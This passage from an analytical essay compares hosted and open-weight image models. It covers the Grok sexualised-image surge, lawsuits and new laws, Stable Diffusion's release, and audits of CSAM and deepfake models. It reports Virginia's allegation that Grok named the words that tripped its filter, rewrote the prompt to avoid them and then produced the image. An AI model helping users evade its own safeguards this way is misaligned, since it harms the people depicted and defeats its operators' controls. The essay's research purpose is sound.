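| 0.1% | 0.1% | 100 | 1,998 | 48.7% |
| 1% | 1% | 1,000 | 19,800 | 49.0% |

This is why companies need human reviewers, or some other second check, before they punish anyone. A service that banned every user whose request it blocked would, in the first case, ban about ten innocent people for each abuser. In the DALL-E 2 preview, too, reviewers confirmed only about 30% of the flags that Jang reported.

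Human review becomes harder as a service grows. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per case, checking 21,880 blocked requests takes about 182 hours, a day's work for 23 people. OpenAI said in September 2026 that people were making more than 3 billion images a week with its models, though The Next Web noted that nobody had independently audited the figure. At that volume and the same assumed rates, the company would miss about 21,000 requests and wrongly block 4.3 million each day, and it would need nearly 4,900 reviewers to check every block. The real rates are probably different, but a company of this size has to automate most of its decisions or review only a sample.

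### What two years of misuse taught OpenAI

A company that can see how people use its model can check whether it was worried about the right risks. When OpenAI launched the GPT-3 API, it worried particularly about influence operations, in which governments or political groups spread misleading material. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including promoting dubious medical products through spam and role-playing racist fantasies.

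OpenAI also limited the length of GPT-3's output because people running influence operations had previously written long misleading articles by hand. When it let a small number of customers generate longer texts, it found that the limit had made little difference to how often people broke the rules. It came to think that short posts, which can make misleading content seem popular, might be the greater danger.

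OpenAI also admitted that it had filtered toxic material from GPT-3's training data less thoroughly than it could have, because it first thought of the model as an internal research project. It said it had been slow to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them. Some safety measures also helped customers. Limits on the number of requests, which OpenAI introduced to reduce spam, helped customers control their spending.

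These lessons are good evidence that hosting a model lets its developer learn from misuse, but weaker evidence that OpenAI prevented most of it, because OpenAI reported catching "hundreds of actors" without estimating how many it missed or how many innocent customers it cut off. In the same post, OpenAI said it was considering publishing statistics on safety incidents that year. It also said its studies of the model's effects on society had often raised more questions than they answered.

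### The app builder and the people behind it

Most of OpenAI's customers for GPT-3 were building the model into their own products, so OpenAI tried to control those products. Before an app could go live, it had to pass OpenAI's review of how risky and open-ended it was, how its builder would deal with misuse, and who its end users were. OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage. It prohibited others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case.

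Open-ended apps worried OpenAI most, because they let anyone produce large amounts of text on any subject. A builder could reduce the risk by narrowing what the app did. Shevlane gives the example of a chatbot that answers only questions about mathematics. The app inserts each question into a template containing several examples in which the chatbot answers questions about mathematics but declines one about an American presidential election. GPT-3 continues the pattern, so it will usually decline other unrelated questions too. OpenAI can read incoming prompts and notice if the builder later drops the template and turns the app into a general chatbot.

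Punishing one of the app's users is harder, because OpenAI may know only which app sent a request. If one of an app's 10,000 users keeps requesting abusive material, OpenAI can block those requests, but closing the app's account would also cut off the other 9,999 users. It can ask the builder to find and ban the offender, or require the builder to include an anonymous code identifying the user in every request. Either way, OpenAI relies on the builder, which has reasons to keep its users. A person banned from one app may also move to another that uses the same model, and OpenAI may have no way to connect the two accounts.

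The safeguards may also differ between an API and a consumer service. OpenAI noted that DALL-E 3 testers using ChatGPT and those using the API sometimes faced different safeguards, and so could get different results. ChatGPT's refusals, for instance, apply only to requests made through ChatGPT. An evaluation of one service may therefore not be a good guide to the other, even when both use the same weights.

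### Surveillance, over-blocking and permission

The logs that help a company catch abusers also record everyone else's requests. People tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships, and the company has to analyse these requests to enforce its rules. Shevlane thinks companies could monitor use in ways that protect privacy, but he lists how to do so among the problems that still need work.

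Wrongly blocking requests also harms users, some more than others. A broad filter for sexual content affects artists and medical illustrators more than people who want pictures of landscapes. Rewriting prompts can also frustrate people whose requests were never a problem. An early version of DALL-E 3 was asked for tiny potato kings in a land of potato farms. It added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman, because instructions for making pictures of people more diverse had affected a prompt that mentioned no people.

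Outside researchers can study a hosted model only as far as its owner permits. In 2020, OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants for its academic access programme but started with very few researchers, giving priority to work on fairness and representation. OpenAI also chose the red team for DALL-E 2. Most of the figures above come from OpenAI's own tests, for which it wrote the rules, chose the prompts and often built the grading system.

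Shevlane suggests that companies could give researchers more access without handing over the weights. For example, a researcher might send in a program that analyses the model's internal workings, and the company would run it and return the results. This would help people who study how models work, but the company could still refuse an analysis it expected to be embarrassing.

Shevlane anticipates the objection that structured access gives AI companies too much power. He replies that publishing a model lets each person use it without giving anyone a say in how others use it. Wider access also doesn't necessarily help the weak. If anyone could buy handcuffs, the police would still be the ones with the legal right to use them, and an employee can't use workplace surveillance software on the boss. He proposes that governments or independent bodies set the rules for access.

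This is a reasonable answer to the claim that publishing weights automatically spreads power, but it does not justify letting the developer decide what people may do with the model. Until someone else sets the rules, the developer makes those decisions, and it has a commercial interest in them.

### Copying a model through its answers

Keeping the weights on a server does not entirely prevent others from copying what the model can do. Someone can send it many prompts, save the answers and train a new model on the pairs. Engineers call this distillation, and some call it model stealing when the owner has not agreed to it. The new model will not have the same weights and may be worse at many tasks, but it can acquire much of the original's ability without the cost of developing it from scratch. Whoever trains it can then run it without the original developer's filters, logs or bans.

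Shevlane recommends limiting the number of requests each user can make, but someone trying to copy the model can open more than one account. At DALL-E 2's early limit of 50 images a day, collecting a million images would take almost 55 years with one account but only 20 days with 1,000. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the company can recognise accounts that belong together. A stricter limit would also hurt customers who legitimately need large volumes, whose requests may look much like a copier's.

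Someone trying to copy the model can also get some examples of its output without going through the developer. Users post many of their pictures online, often with the prompts that produced them, and the developer cannot stop others from gathering these.

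## Why can a consumer service still do harm at scale?

Filters and bans work only as well as the rules behind them, which are written by the company that hosts the model. In a consumer service, that company also tends to earn more as use grows, including use by people whom stricter rules would turn away. A serious example is Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which people can use through its own app and website or through Musk's social network X (formerly Twitter). In eleven days around New Year 2026, Grok posted an estimated 3 million sexualised images on X.

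### One reply under a photograph

Someone who wants to undress a stranger in a photo with a downloaded model has to install software, find a suitable model and run it on a good graphics card. On X, a user could reply to a woman's photograph with a request such as "put her in a bikini" (SpaceDaily's example), and Grok would post the altered picture in public. The user needed no skill and didn't have to look for an audience, because the woman and her followers were already there. Midjourney's bot had answered requests in a chat since 2022, but Grok worked on a site where millions of people post pictures of themselves.

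*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* article by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), quotes Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse. Ahmed said that "nudifying" tools already existed, but none had been as easy to use, as widely distributed or as closely tied to a large platform as Grok.

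As the host, xAI could have refused such requests. OpenAI had rejected photographs uploaded to DALL-E 2 if they contained realistic faces. xAI let users edit photographs of strangers, and it also offered a "spicy" mode in Grok Imagine, its image and video tool. This mode was separate from the public replies on X, though many accounts of the episode conflate the two. People used the spicy mode privately on Grok's app or website, where they could generate nudity.

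xAI had several months' warning about both. Users were already getting Grok to replace women's clothes with bikinis or lingerie in May 2025. That August, a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America asked the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of all 50 states to investigate the spicy mode. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Consumer advocates demand probe into xAI's Grok Imagine platform*, the coalition warned that building such a feature into a consumer product could normalise abuse "at scale".

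### From a new feature to millions of images

In December 2025, xAI introduced a new image-editing feature on X. On 31 December, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body added to it. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with them, about 14 times as many. Musk's posts probably encouraged people, but the feature was new and the trend had already started, so we can't tell from the timing how much he added.

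The owner of a consumer service also learns quickly what attracts users. On 6 January, X's head of product announced that engagement over four days had been the highest in the company's history, but he did not mention the images.

### How many images were there?

CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 posts from the 4,621,335 posts with images that Grok's account had made between 29 December and 8 January. Its researchers used AI to help classify them. They found 12,995 sexualised images, including 101 that appeared to depict children. To estimate a total, they multiplied each share of the sample by the number of posts:

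- 4,621,335 × 12,995 / 20,000 = 3,002,712 sexualised images
- 4,621,335 × 101 / 20,000 = 23,338 sexualised images that appeared to depict children

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces these counts. The smaller estimate is less precise because it comes from only 101 images. The standard error of a small count is roughly its square root, here about 10, and each image in the sample represents about 231 posts, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19,000 to 28,000 images. The margin for the larger estimate is about 31,000 images either way, which is a smaller share of its total.

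These margins account for chance in which images were sampled, but not for classification mistakes. Those mistakes matter most for the rarer category, where wrongly flagging one in every thousand of the other images would add about 20 to the count of 101.

IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued* reports that CCDH's study did not establish whether the people in the pictures had consented, whether the original photographs were already sexualised, or whether any image was illegal. The figure of 23,338 is therefore an estimate of images that looked like sexualised pictures of children, not a count of confirmed CSAM. Of the 101 such images in the sample, 29 were still publicly accessible in posts on X on 15 January.

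CCDH's broad definition of "sexualised" included people in underwear or swimwear, as well as people in sexual positions or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. A woman who asked Grok to change the beach behind her in her own holiday photograph could therefore have added to the total if she was in swimwear.

Two other estimates help to check the figure. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to detect women and another to detect sexual content in 525,000 of Grok's images, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour on a single day in early January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). CCDH's total works out at about 11,400 an hour.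 The estimates need not match, because they cover different days and use different definitions, but all of them are very large.

Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. At the average rate in CCDH's estimate, Grok posted that many sexualised images in less than four hours. The forum's videos were generally more serious than a bikini picture, so the comparison is a better measure of reach than of the harm to each victim.

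Outsiders could make these counts because Grok posted its answers in public. They know much less about what people made on the app and website. The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics examined 800 pieces of content recovered from those services and judged that almost a tenth were photorealistic depictions of very young people in sexual activity. The sample wasn't random, so nobody can use it to estimate how common such content is across those services. The company can also make research on X harder. Writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked the group's research into sexual AI images on the platform, a problem he says goes well beyond Grok. In 2023, X sued CCDH over its collection of data for an earlier study. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

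### Each limit left another way in

xAI and X restricted Grok several times in early 2026. The table lists the main changes.

| Date in 2026 | New limit | What users could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 January (accounts differ) | Only paying users could get images from Grok's account on X | Paying users could make the same images; others could use the "Edit image" button on X, or Grok's app and website |
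| 14 January | Grok's account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis | Users could still get leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and could make sexual images privately on the app and website |
| By 19 March | Only paying subscribers could use Grok Imagine on the app and website | Subscribers kept access, and in June *Wired* reported that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women |

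The first limit sharply reduced the number of images on X, but it let paying users request the same images as before. Futurism (2026) objected that users could keep making nonconsensual sexual images "as long as they pay up". A paywall has some value as a safety measure because it deters casual users and leaves a payment record that can help identify an abuser. However, the company also earns money from the users who remain.

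In early February, after the new limits, Reuters tested Grok again and found that it still produced sexualised images of people even when the user had said that the subject did not consent, according to NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX*. A filter can't tell from a picture whether the subject consented, but in these tests the user had given that information in the prompt.

### What Virginia and Oregon allege

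Thirty-five attorneys general of American states and territories wrote to xAI on 23 January, asking it to remove the existing images, act against the users who had made them and let people on X decide whether Grok could edit their content (Virgin Islands Department of Justice, *Attorney General Gordon C. Rhea Demands Action from xAI*, 2026).

Ten months later, on 23 November, Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue. Baltimore had already sued under a local consumer law in March (City of Baltimore, *Complaint*, 2026), as had more than a dozen individuals by November. The defendant had a new name by then because SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February and renamed its AI division SpaceX Super Intelligence in October.

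Both states rely on consumer protection law. They allege that the companies told users their products were safe while failing to stop Grok from making sexual images of real people, including children. Because this approach focuses on what the companies promised and delivered, it suits people who used X or Grok and believed the promises better than people who appear in an image but never had an account.

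Virginia also makes claims about the company's motives, according to Fox 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026). The state alleges that Musk pressed staff to loosen the limits on Grok Imagine in 2025, when xAI was behind its rivals in market share. The state also alleges that xAI's safety team had only two or three people before the tool's launch, and that X's revenue from mobile in-app purchases rose 18% in one day after the January paywall.

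Virginia also says that between September and December 2025, xAI sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. It alleges that police could not at first use more than 90% of them because xAI left out basic data about users and their locations until the centre intervened. If this is true, the company detected the suspected abuse but did not at first pass on the records investigators needed to find the people behind it.

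Virginia's investigators also tested Grok shortly before the suit. They say it blocked some requests to edit a photograph but carried out similar requests that were worded differently. When they asked why it had refused, Grok listed the words that had triggered the filter, wrote a new prompt without them and, when asked, carried it out.

No court has ruled on these allegations. In a reply reported in *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok’s ‘Spicy Mode’ And Sexual Deepfakes* (Gantert, 2026), the company said that it bans sexual content involving minors and explicit images of real people made without their consent. It said that people who made such material had deliberately broken its terms and worked around its safeguards, and that it had quickly strengthened those safeguards. According to the company, automated systems check every prompt and image, and it reports offenders to the police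 where appropriate. It has sued at least two people, accusing them of using Grok to make CSAM.

This defence may be right about some of the worst material. It is less convincing for the pictures that spread across X in early January, when a plain request for a bikini was often enough. Virginia's test, if accurate, weakens the defence further, because users need little effort to get around a filter if the chatbot will write the prompt for them. The two sides are also partly talking about different images. The company's rule concerns explicit images, but many of CCDH's 3 million show people in swimwear or underwear, which the rule may never have forbidden.

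### Did the company lack the power or the motive?

The Grok case suggests that hosting gives a company some power to prevent misuse, but not complete power. X reduced the flow of images within days by changing a setting, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot do. It could also have turned off photo editing entirely while it worked on better filters. But when it banned bikinis, users asked for leotards instead, and a filter strict enough to stop every such request would also refuse legitimate requests from swimwear shops and people editing their own pictures.

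The claim that xAI put growth ahead of safety is harder to support, because the main evidence for it comes from Virginia's complaint, which the company has not had to answer in court. The public record does show that xAI kept the feature running during a surge in traffic, despite earlier warnings, and tightened its rules as pressure grew. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia the next day and the Philippines the following week. X announced its stricter limits on 14 January, the day California's attorney general opened an investigation. Malaysia restored access after X announced extra safeguards, and the Philippines did so after xAI promised to remove certain tools.

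So the company did have reasons to prevent misuse once regulators could make it lose users. These dates are consistent with outside pressure having made it act, but also with the company needing two weeks to work out a remedy. A hosted service is easier to pressure this way than a downloadable model, because there is a single company to block, sue or fine.

OpenAI also hosted its model and wanted customers in 2022, but it treated photographs more strictly, giving up some popular uses to reduce the risk of abuse. A company that hosts its model chooses which uses to allow, and companies with different owners, competitors and reputations to protect will decide differently.

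### Laws against the image and laws against the tool

Governments have tried to make the decision less voluntary. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act helps victims only after someone has published the picture, and usually after the victims have found it themselves. It defines intimate images by nudity or sexual conduct, so it probably doesn't cover many of the bikini pictures.

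A Minnesota law penalizes the companies that provide the tools, with fines of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. The British government announced in January that it would bring into force an offence of creating such images with AI. Jess Asato, a member of the British parliament, is suing xAI, which argues that obviously fictitious images cannot breach a person's right to privacy. Canada's privacy commissioner in effect rejected a similar distinction between real and artificial pictures, and found in June that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law.

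Canadian legislators also considered what counts as intimate. They amended a criminal justice bill to cover "nearly nude" AI images, but voted down a proposal to add pictures that place someone in a sexualised or humiliating context, such as by showing them in a transparent swimsuit or covered in bruises.

The European Union's ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, is the broadest of these measures. It amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). Under the text quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), nobody may sell, put into service or use an AI system that makes realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of the person in "sexually explicit activities", without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers CSAM. As with the American law, the wording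 may not cover a picture of someone in an ordinary bikini.

The ban plainly covers an app built to undress people. The test is harder to apply to a general image generator. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that a provider also breaks the law if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of its system and it has not taken "reasonable and adequate safety measures". A regulator could repeatedly send a service the same sort of request and record how often it complies, which is the kind of evidence Virginia says it gathered. The company could respond with its own error rates and describe its filters.

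This puts most of the burden on providers. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that users' duties under the AI Act do not extend to people acting in a purely personal capacity, so other laws apply to someone who makes such a picture at home. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court.

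The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported that, on the first day, the European Commission used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudifying apps on their services. App stores and search engines can cut off many small apps at once, including those built on models that anyone can download.

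Some supporters of stricter rules dislike how the EU made this one. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, describes the new prohibitions in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) as "purported to address real harms" and argues that legislators rushed them through the wrong procedure. It also points out that companies can still export systems that are illegal inside the EU. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027 and has not yet decided how much a general image service must do for its safety measures to count as adequate.

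## What followed when Stable Diffusion's weights were published?

On 22 August 2022, Stability AI and its partners let anyone download Stable Diffusion's weights. In doing so, they gave up the kind of control that X later used to restrict Grok. People have since used the model for illustration, research and abuse, usually without Stability AI knowing.

### What came with the weights

The release included the weights, the code for running them, a notebook of example code, and a model card describing the model's training and limits. Willison put the weights at about 4.2 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a DVD. Stability AI recommended Nvidia chips and promised versions for other hardware. Within a week, a programmer had published instructions for running the model on Apple's M1 computers.

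Stability AI also supplied a safety classifier to remove unwanted pictures. It was on by default, but the company said that users could readily adjust it. A filter on a company's server applies to everyone because users cannot change the code, but anyone running the model on a home computer can turn the filter off. It helps a teacher who wants to avoid accidental nudity, but it does not stop someone who wants a sexual picture of a colleague.

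*OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, a case study by Casper, Christoffersen and Yew on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that the classifier worked poorly and that users could simply disable it. It also reports that someone leaked the weights a few days before the official release. A July 2023 update was meant to block some of the worst material. *Stable Diffusion*, a critical review by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media for children, points out that anyone could remove the new protections or keep using an older version.

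### What can the licence enforce?

CompVis, the research group where the model's method originated, published the licence, *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022). It gives everyone a free and permanent right to use, alter and share the model, provided they follow eleven restrictions. Users may not break the law with the model, exploit or harm minors, harass people, or spread false information in order to hurt someone. They also may not use it to give medical advice or predict who will commit a crime. The list doesn't name nonconsensual intimate imagery, but the bans on harassment and illegal use would cover much of it.

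Anyone who passes on Stable Diffusion must pass on the licence's restrictions too, including companies that offer it as a hosted service and people who share altered versions. The licence also covers new models trained to imitate Stable Diffusion's output.

Suppose a man uses Stable Diffusion on his own computer to make a sexual picture of a colleague, then posts it anonymously. To enforce the licence, the copyright owner would have to find the picture, show that it came from Stable Diffusion, identify the man, and sue him in a court with authority over him. The colleague has the strongest reason to sue, but never agreed to the licence and probably could not rely on it. The police might identify the man, but they would be enforcing the criminal law, which applies with or without a licence.

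In the licence, the developers also reserve the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise" and ask users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. But the downloaded model runs without contacting them, so they cannot switch it off. The legal scholar Andres Guadamuz welcomed the release but feared that the list of banned uses was "practically impossible to enforce".

The restrictions matter more to businesses. A copyright owner can identify and sue a company that sells access to Stable Diffusion. The company must also include the restrictions in its own terms, which gives it grounds to close an abusive customer's account. The licence therefore works better when people use the model through a company than when they run it anonymously on their own hardware.

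### New tools within a week

On 29 August 2022, a week after the release, Willison described an "explosion of innovation" around the model. In his favourite example, a Reddit user drew a crude picture of a desert with a few grey blocks under a dome, gave it to Stable Diffusion with a written description, and got back a detailed futuristic city with the same composition. Willison had tried to recreate his own photographs with DALL-E, but could never get the composition right using words alone.

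Other people were building a graphical interface for home computers and a plug-in for Photoshop. One user ran a clip from Disney's *Aladdin* through the model frame by frame to make it look three-dimensional. Willison didn't think the result was very good, but he was impressed that it took only a short script and a two-word prompt. OpenAI could have built any of these tools for DALL-E 2, but with Stable Diffusion people could try an idea without first persuading Stability AI that it was worthwhile.

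Users also fine-tuned the model for particular styles and subjects. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) cites a study that found more than 100,000 fine-tuned variants of Stable Diffusion on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. The two most popular versions on Hugging Face were together downloaded about 5 million times a month. These figures show that many people valued being able to alter the model, but not how many variants were good or how many people used them.

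Running the model locally keeps a designer's unannounced product or a family photograph private. It also protects people from a company's later decisions. Guadamuz noted that the code would survive even if Stability AI disappeared.

### Research that needs the weights

Outsiders could study Stable Diffusion in ways they could not study DALL-E 2. For example, they could test it for memorisation, which is when a model reproduces pictures from its training data. OpenAI had tested DALL-E 2 for this with 50,000 captions. At the early limit of 50 images a day, an outside researcher with one account would have needed 1,000 days to repeat the test, and could not have compared the results with the training images because OpenAI had not published them. With Stable Diffusion, a researcher can generate as many pictures as the hardware allows and compare them with the public training dataset.

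This research needs both the weights and the data. Kapoor and colleagues similarly argue that researchers must be able to examine the training data, as well as the weights, to find out whether a model amplifies biases in that data. They add that access to the weights makes studies easier to repeat, because companies regularly retire hosted models, while a saved copy stays the same. It also allows research that safety filters would obstruct, such as simulations of online behavior, which may need to include abusive language.

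In exchange, open-weight developers usually cannot learn from users' requests and complaints, which help the owner of a hosted model to improve it.

### Stanford's audit of the training data

Because LAION-5B, the source of Stable Diffusion's training data, was public, an outsider was also able to discover child sexual abuse material in it. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported many hundreds of known instances.

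Thiel worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research centre that studied online abuse. He compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known illegal material, then used classifiers and searches for similar images to find new candidates, which outside organisations checked. According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), he examined more than 32 million entries in the dataset of over 5 billion. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008. The confirmed figure is a minimum for the whole dataset, since the audit covered less than 1% of it.

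Thiel's audit is stronger evidence about the dataset than about the model. Stable Diffusion learned from parts of LAION-5B, so some of the images that Thiel found may not have been in its training data. The audit also did not establish how the illegal images affected the model's abilities. Hendrix (2023), who interviewed Thiel, wrote only that such material may have contributed to models' ability to produce realistic abuse images. The discovery was serious even if the images had no such effect, because the dataset pointed its users to pictures of real children being abused.

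LAION, the nonprofit that compiled the dataset, took it offline along with the smaller LAION-400M. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* (2024) reported that LAION published a cleaned version the following year, with thousands of links removed. The models were harder to deal with. According to The Decoder, the Stanford study described Stable Diffusion 1.5 as particularly likely to produce such material and recommended ending its distribution. Thiel told Fortune (2023) that "legitimate platforms" could stop offering versions of the model for download, especially versions without safeguards.

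About a year later, Hawkins and colleagues found that the basic version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face. Most of those downloads may have been for harmless purposes, but the recommendation had not taken the model out of ordinary use. Removing it from Hugging Face would not have affected the copies people already had.

### The Internet Watch Foundation's counts

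The Internet Watch Foundation is a British organisation that finds and removes child sexual abuse material online. In 2025, its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse, according to its report *Harm without limits* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024.

The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a total of 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025, which implies about 7,000 for 2024. Subtracting the videos shows that the number of still images fell from roughly 7,000 in 2024 to 4,600 in 2025. In the first half of 2026, the IWF assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated still images, about 40% more than in all of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

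The IWF says that its totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports, so a one-third drop in the image count does not necessarily mean that offenders made a third fewer images. But the rise from 13 videos to 3,443 is so large that it almost certainly reflects a real increase. AI-generated material is still a small proportion of all the child sexual abuse material the IWF handles.

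The IWF does not give a percentage for how much of this material came from open models. Its 2026 report calls open-source systems "the tool of choice" for offenders, because they run locally without effective moderation. Its analysts have also seen offenders warn one another against hosted services, whose records might identify them. These observations are well informed, since the analysts see a great deal of the material, and they give a plausible reason for the preference, but they don't measure which model made each image.

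The foundation says that the release of several open-source video models in 2025 "may also have contributed" to the rise, but it bases this on its analysts' experience rather than recorded data. Hosted services have this problem too. If Virginia's account of the 135,000 reports that xAI made in late 2025 is right, many people are not deterred by a company's ability to see what they do.

Offenders' warnings to each other suggest that logging deters some of them. Publishing the weights gives those offenders a way to avoid logging, which a hosted service would not. The IWF's evidence is therefore more useful for explaining why offenders might choose an open model than for estimating how many images would not exist without one.

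### Counting models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, looked for fine-tuned models meant to produce deepfakes, which are realistic artificial images of identifiable people. On Civitai, they found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads in total since the site opened in November 2022. Some of the people depicted were not well known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

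The researchers then examined 15,349 variants of two families of open models on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged from each variant's name and description whether it was meant to depict a real person. They did not generate any images, for ethical reasons.

| Base model | Variants studied | Meant to depict a real person | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 10,991 | 810 | 7.3% |
| Flux | 4,358 | 1,271 | 29% |

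Flux is a newer model from Black Forest Labs. Of the variants that depicted real people, 96% depicted women. The study found no sign that any of them had consented.

The link to open models is much firmer here than in the IWF's reports, because every item in the sample was a variant of a model whose weights anyone could download. The link to sexual images is less certain. A model of a film star can make non-sexual pictures of her, and only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy". But Civitai prohibits sexual depictions of real people, so people who intend to make them have a reason not to advertise it.

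Download counts are also a poor measure of how many images people made. One person may download 50 models and never use them, while another may make thousands of pictures with one. The study could not include models that people kept to themselves or shared privately. It is good evidence that many people wanted these tools and could easily get them, but it does not show how many victims there were.

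The same study also gives some support to defenders of open models. Measured by variants and downloads, abuse was a substantial use of the published weights but not the main one. More than 90% of the Stable Diffusion variants it examined were apparently not meant to depict real people, and the deepfake variants accounted for about 8.5% of Stable Diffusion downloads in the Civitai sample.

### How much did the weights add?

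The marginal risk of an open model is H₁ − H₀, where H₁ is the expected harm if the developer publishes the weights and H₀ is the expected harm if it does not. If people used Stable Diffusion to make 1,000 abusive pictures, but would have made 600 of them with other tools, the release added 400. Counting the harmful images made with a model does not measure this difference, and nobody can observe both H₁ and H₀.

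Kapoor and colleagues propose a framework for estimating the difference. They considered seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, cyberattacks and nonconsensual intimate imagery, and found that most earlier studies did not clearly assess what open models added. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the record of a meeting at Columbia University, summarises the six steps of their framework:

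1. Specify the threat: who might misuse the model, and how.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Examine the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of the additional risk from publishing the weights.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against that additional risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

One threat is a man who wants to humiliate a former partner. He has a few photographs of her, an ordinary gaming computer and no skill at editing pictures. The answer could differ for another threat, such as a business that sells nudified images to thousands of customers.

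People had been faking sexual pictures with Photoshop for years before Stable Diffusion's weights were published in 2022. Casper and colleagues also mention nudifying apps in their case study, along with a 2019 study that found about 15,000 deepfake videos online. An estimated 96% of deepfake videos were pornographic. Casper and colleagues argue that the older methods all required a lot of skill, time or pictures of the victim. That is convincing for Photoshop but less so for nudifying apps, which are designed to do the work for the user.

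The existing defences were weak. Reddit banned several forums devoted to AI pornography, but it could only act on what people posted on its own site. Police sometimes told victims of deepfakes simply to "go offline". Hosted models were better protected against misuse. Casper and colleagues knew of no clear case in which someone had got DALL-E 2 to produce particularly offensive content, though they relied partly on anecdotes from Reddit.

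Publishing Stable Diffusion's weights gave the former partner an image generator that he could adapt to a particular person and use in private as often as he liked, with no company to refuse or record his requests. The number of deepfake variants shows that many people adapted the model to depict particular people. Hawkins and colleagues also cite an 87% rise in sexually explicit deepfakes from 2022 to 2023. The timing fits the model's release, but other tools improved in the same period, so we cannot attribute the whole increase to Stable Diffusion.

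The additional risk is hard to defend against on users' own computers and easier to defend against where people share models or pictures. Civitai has blocked about 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce child sexual abuse material. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site meant to make realistic pictures of minors, which it prohibits, but they found 1,884 in their sample that depicted real people. They attribute this partly to Civitai's rules, which banned sexual example images of real people but did not clearly ban models of people who had not consented. Hugging Face required consent but still hosted almost 200 such models.

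So a hosting site can make these models harder to find by adopting and enforcing a clear rule. The study also found that one user had uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" models, so banning a few accounts might remove many of them. These measures would affect casual users more than people who share files privately. It is now also illegal in Britain to adapt a model to produce child sexual abuse material or to distribute such a model.

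The largest uncertainty is what would have happened if Stability AI had kept the weights private. Another developer might have published a similar model a few months later, in which case some of the harm would have happened anyway, only later. People who could not get an open model might have used nudifying apps instead, or might have given up. The available studies do not measure either effect.

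Publishing the weights in 2022 probably added considerable risk of intimate images of private individuals and child sexual abuse material, because the leading hosted services refused such requests and kept records. It probably added less risk of fake videos of famous actresses, which were already common. The available data aren't good enough to quantify either increase.

The risk an open model adds also changes over time. By January 2026, someone who wanted a picture of a stranger in a bikini could ask Grok for one, so an open model added less to that threat than it would have in 2022. But a new model can still add risk when older ones are already available. The number of new deepfake models on Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December.

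### Was it right to publish?

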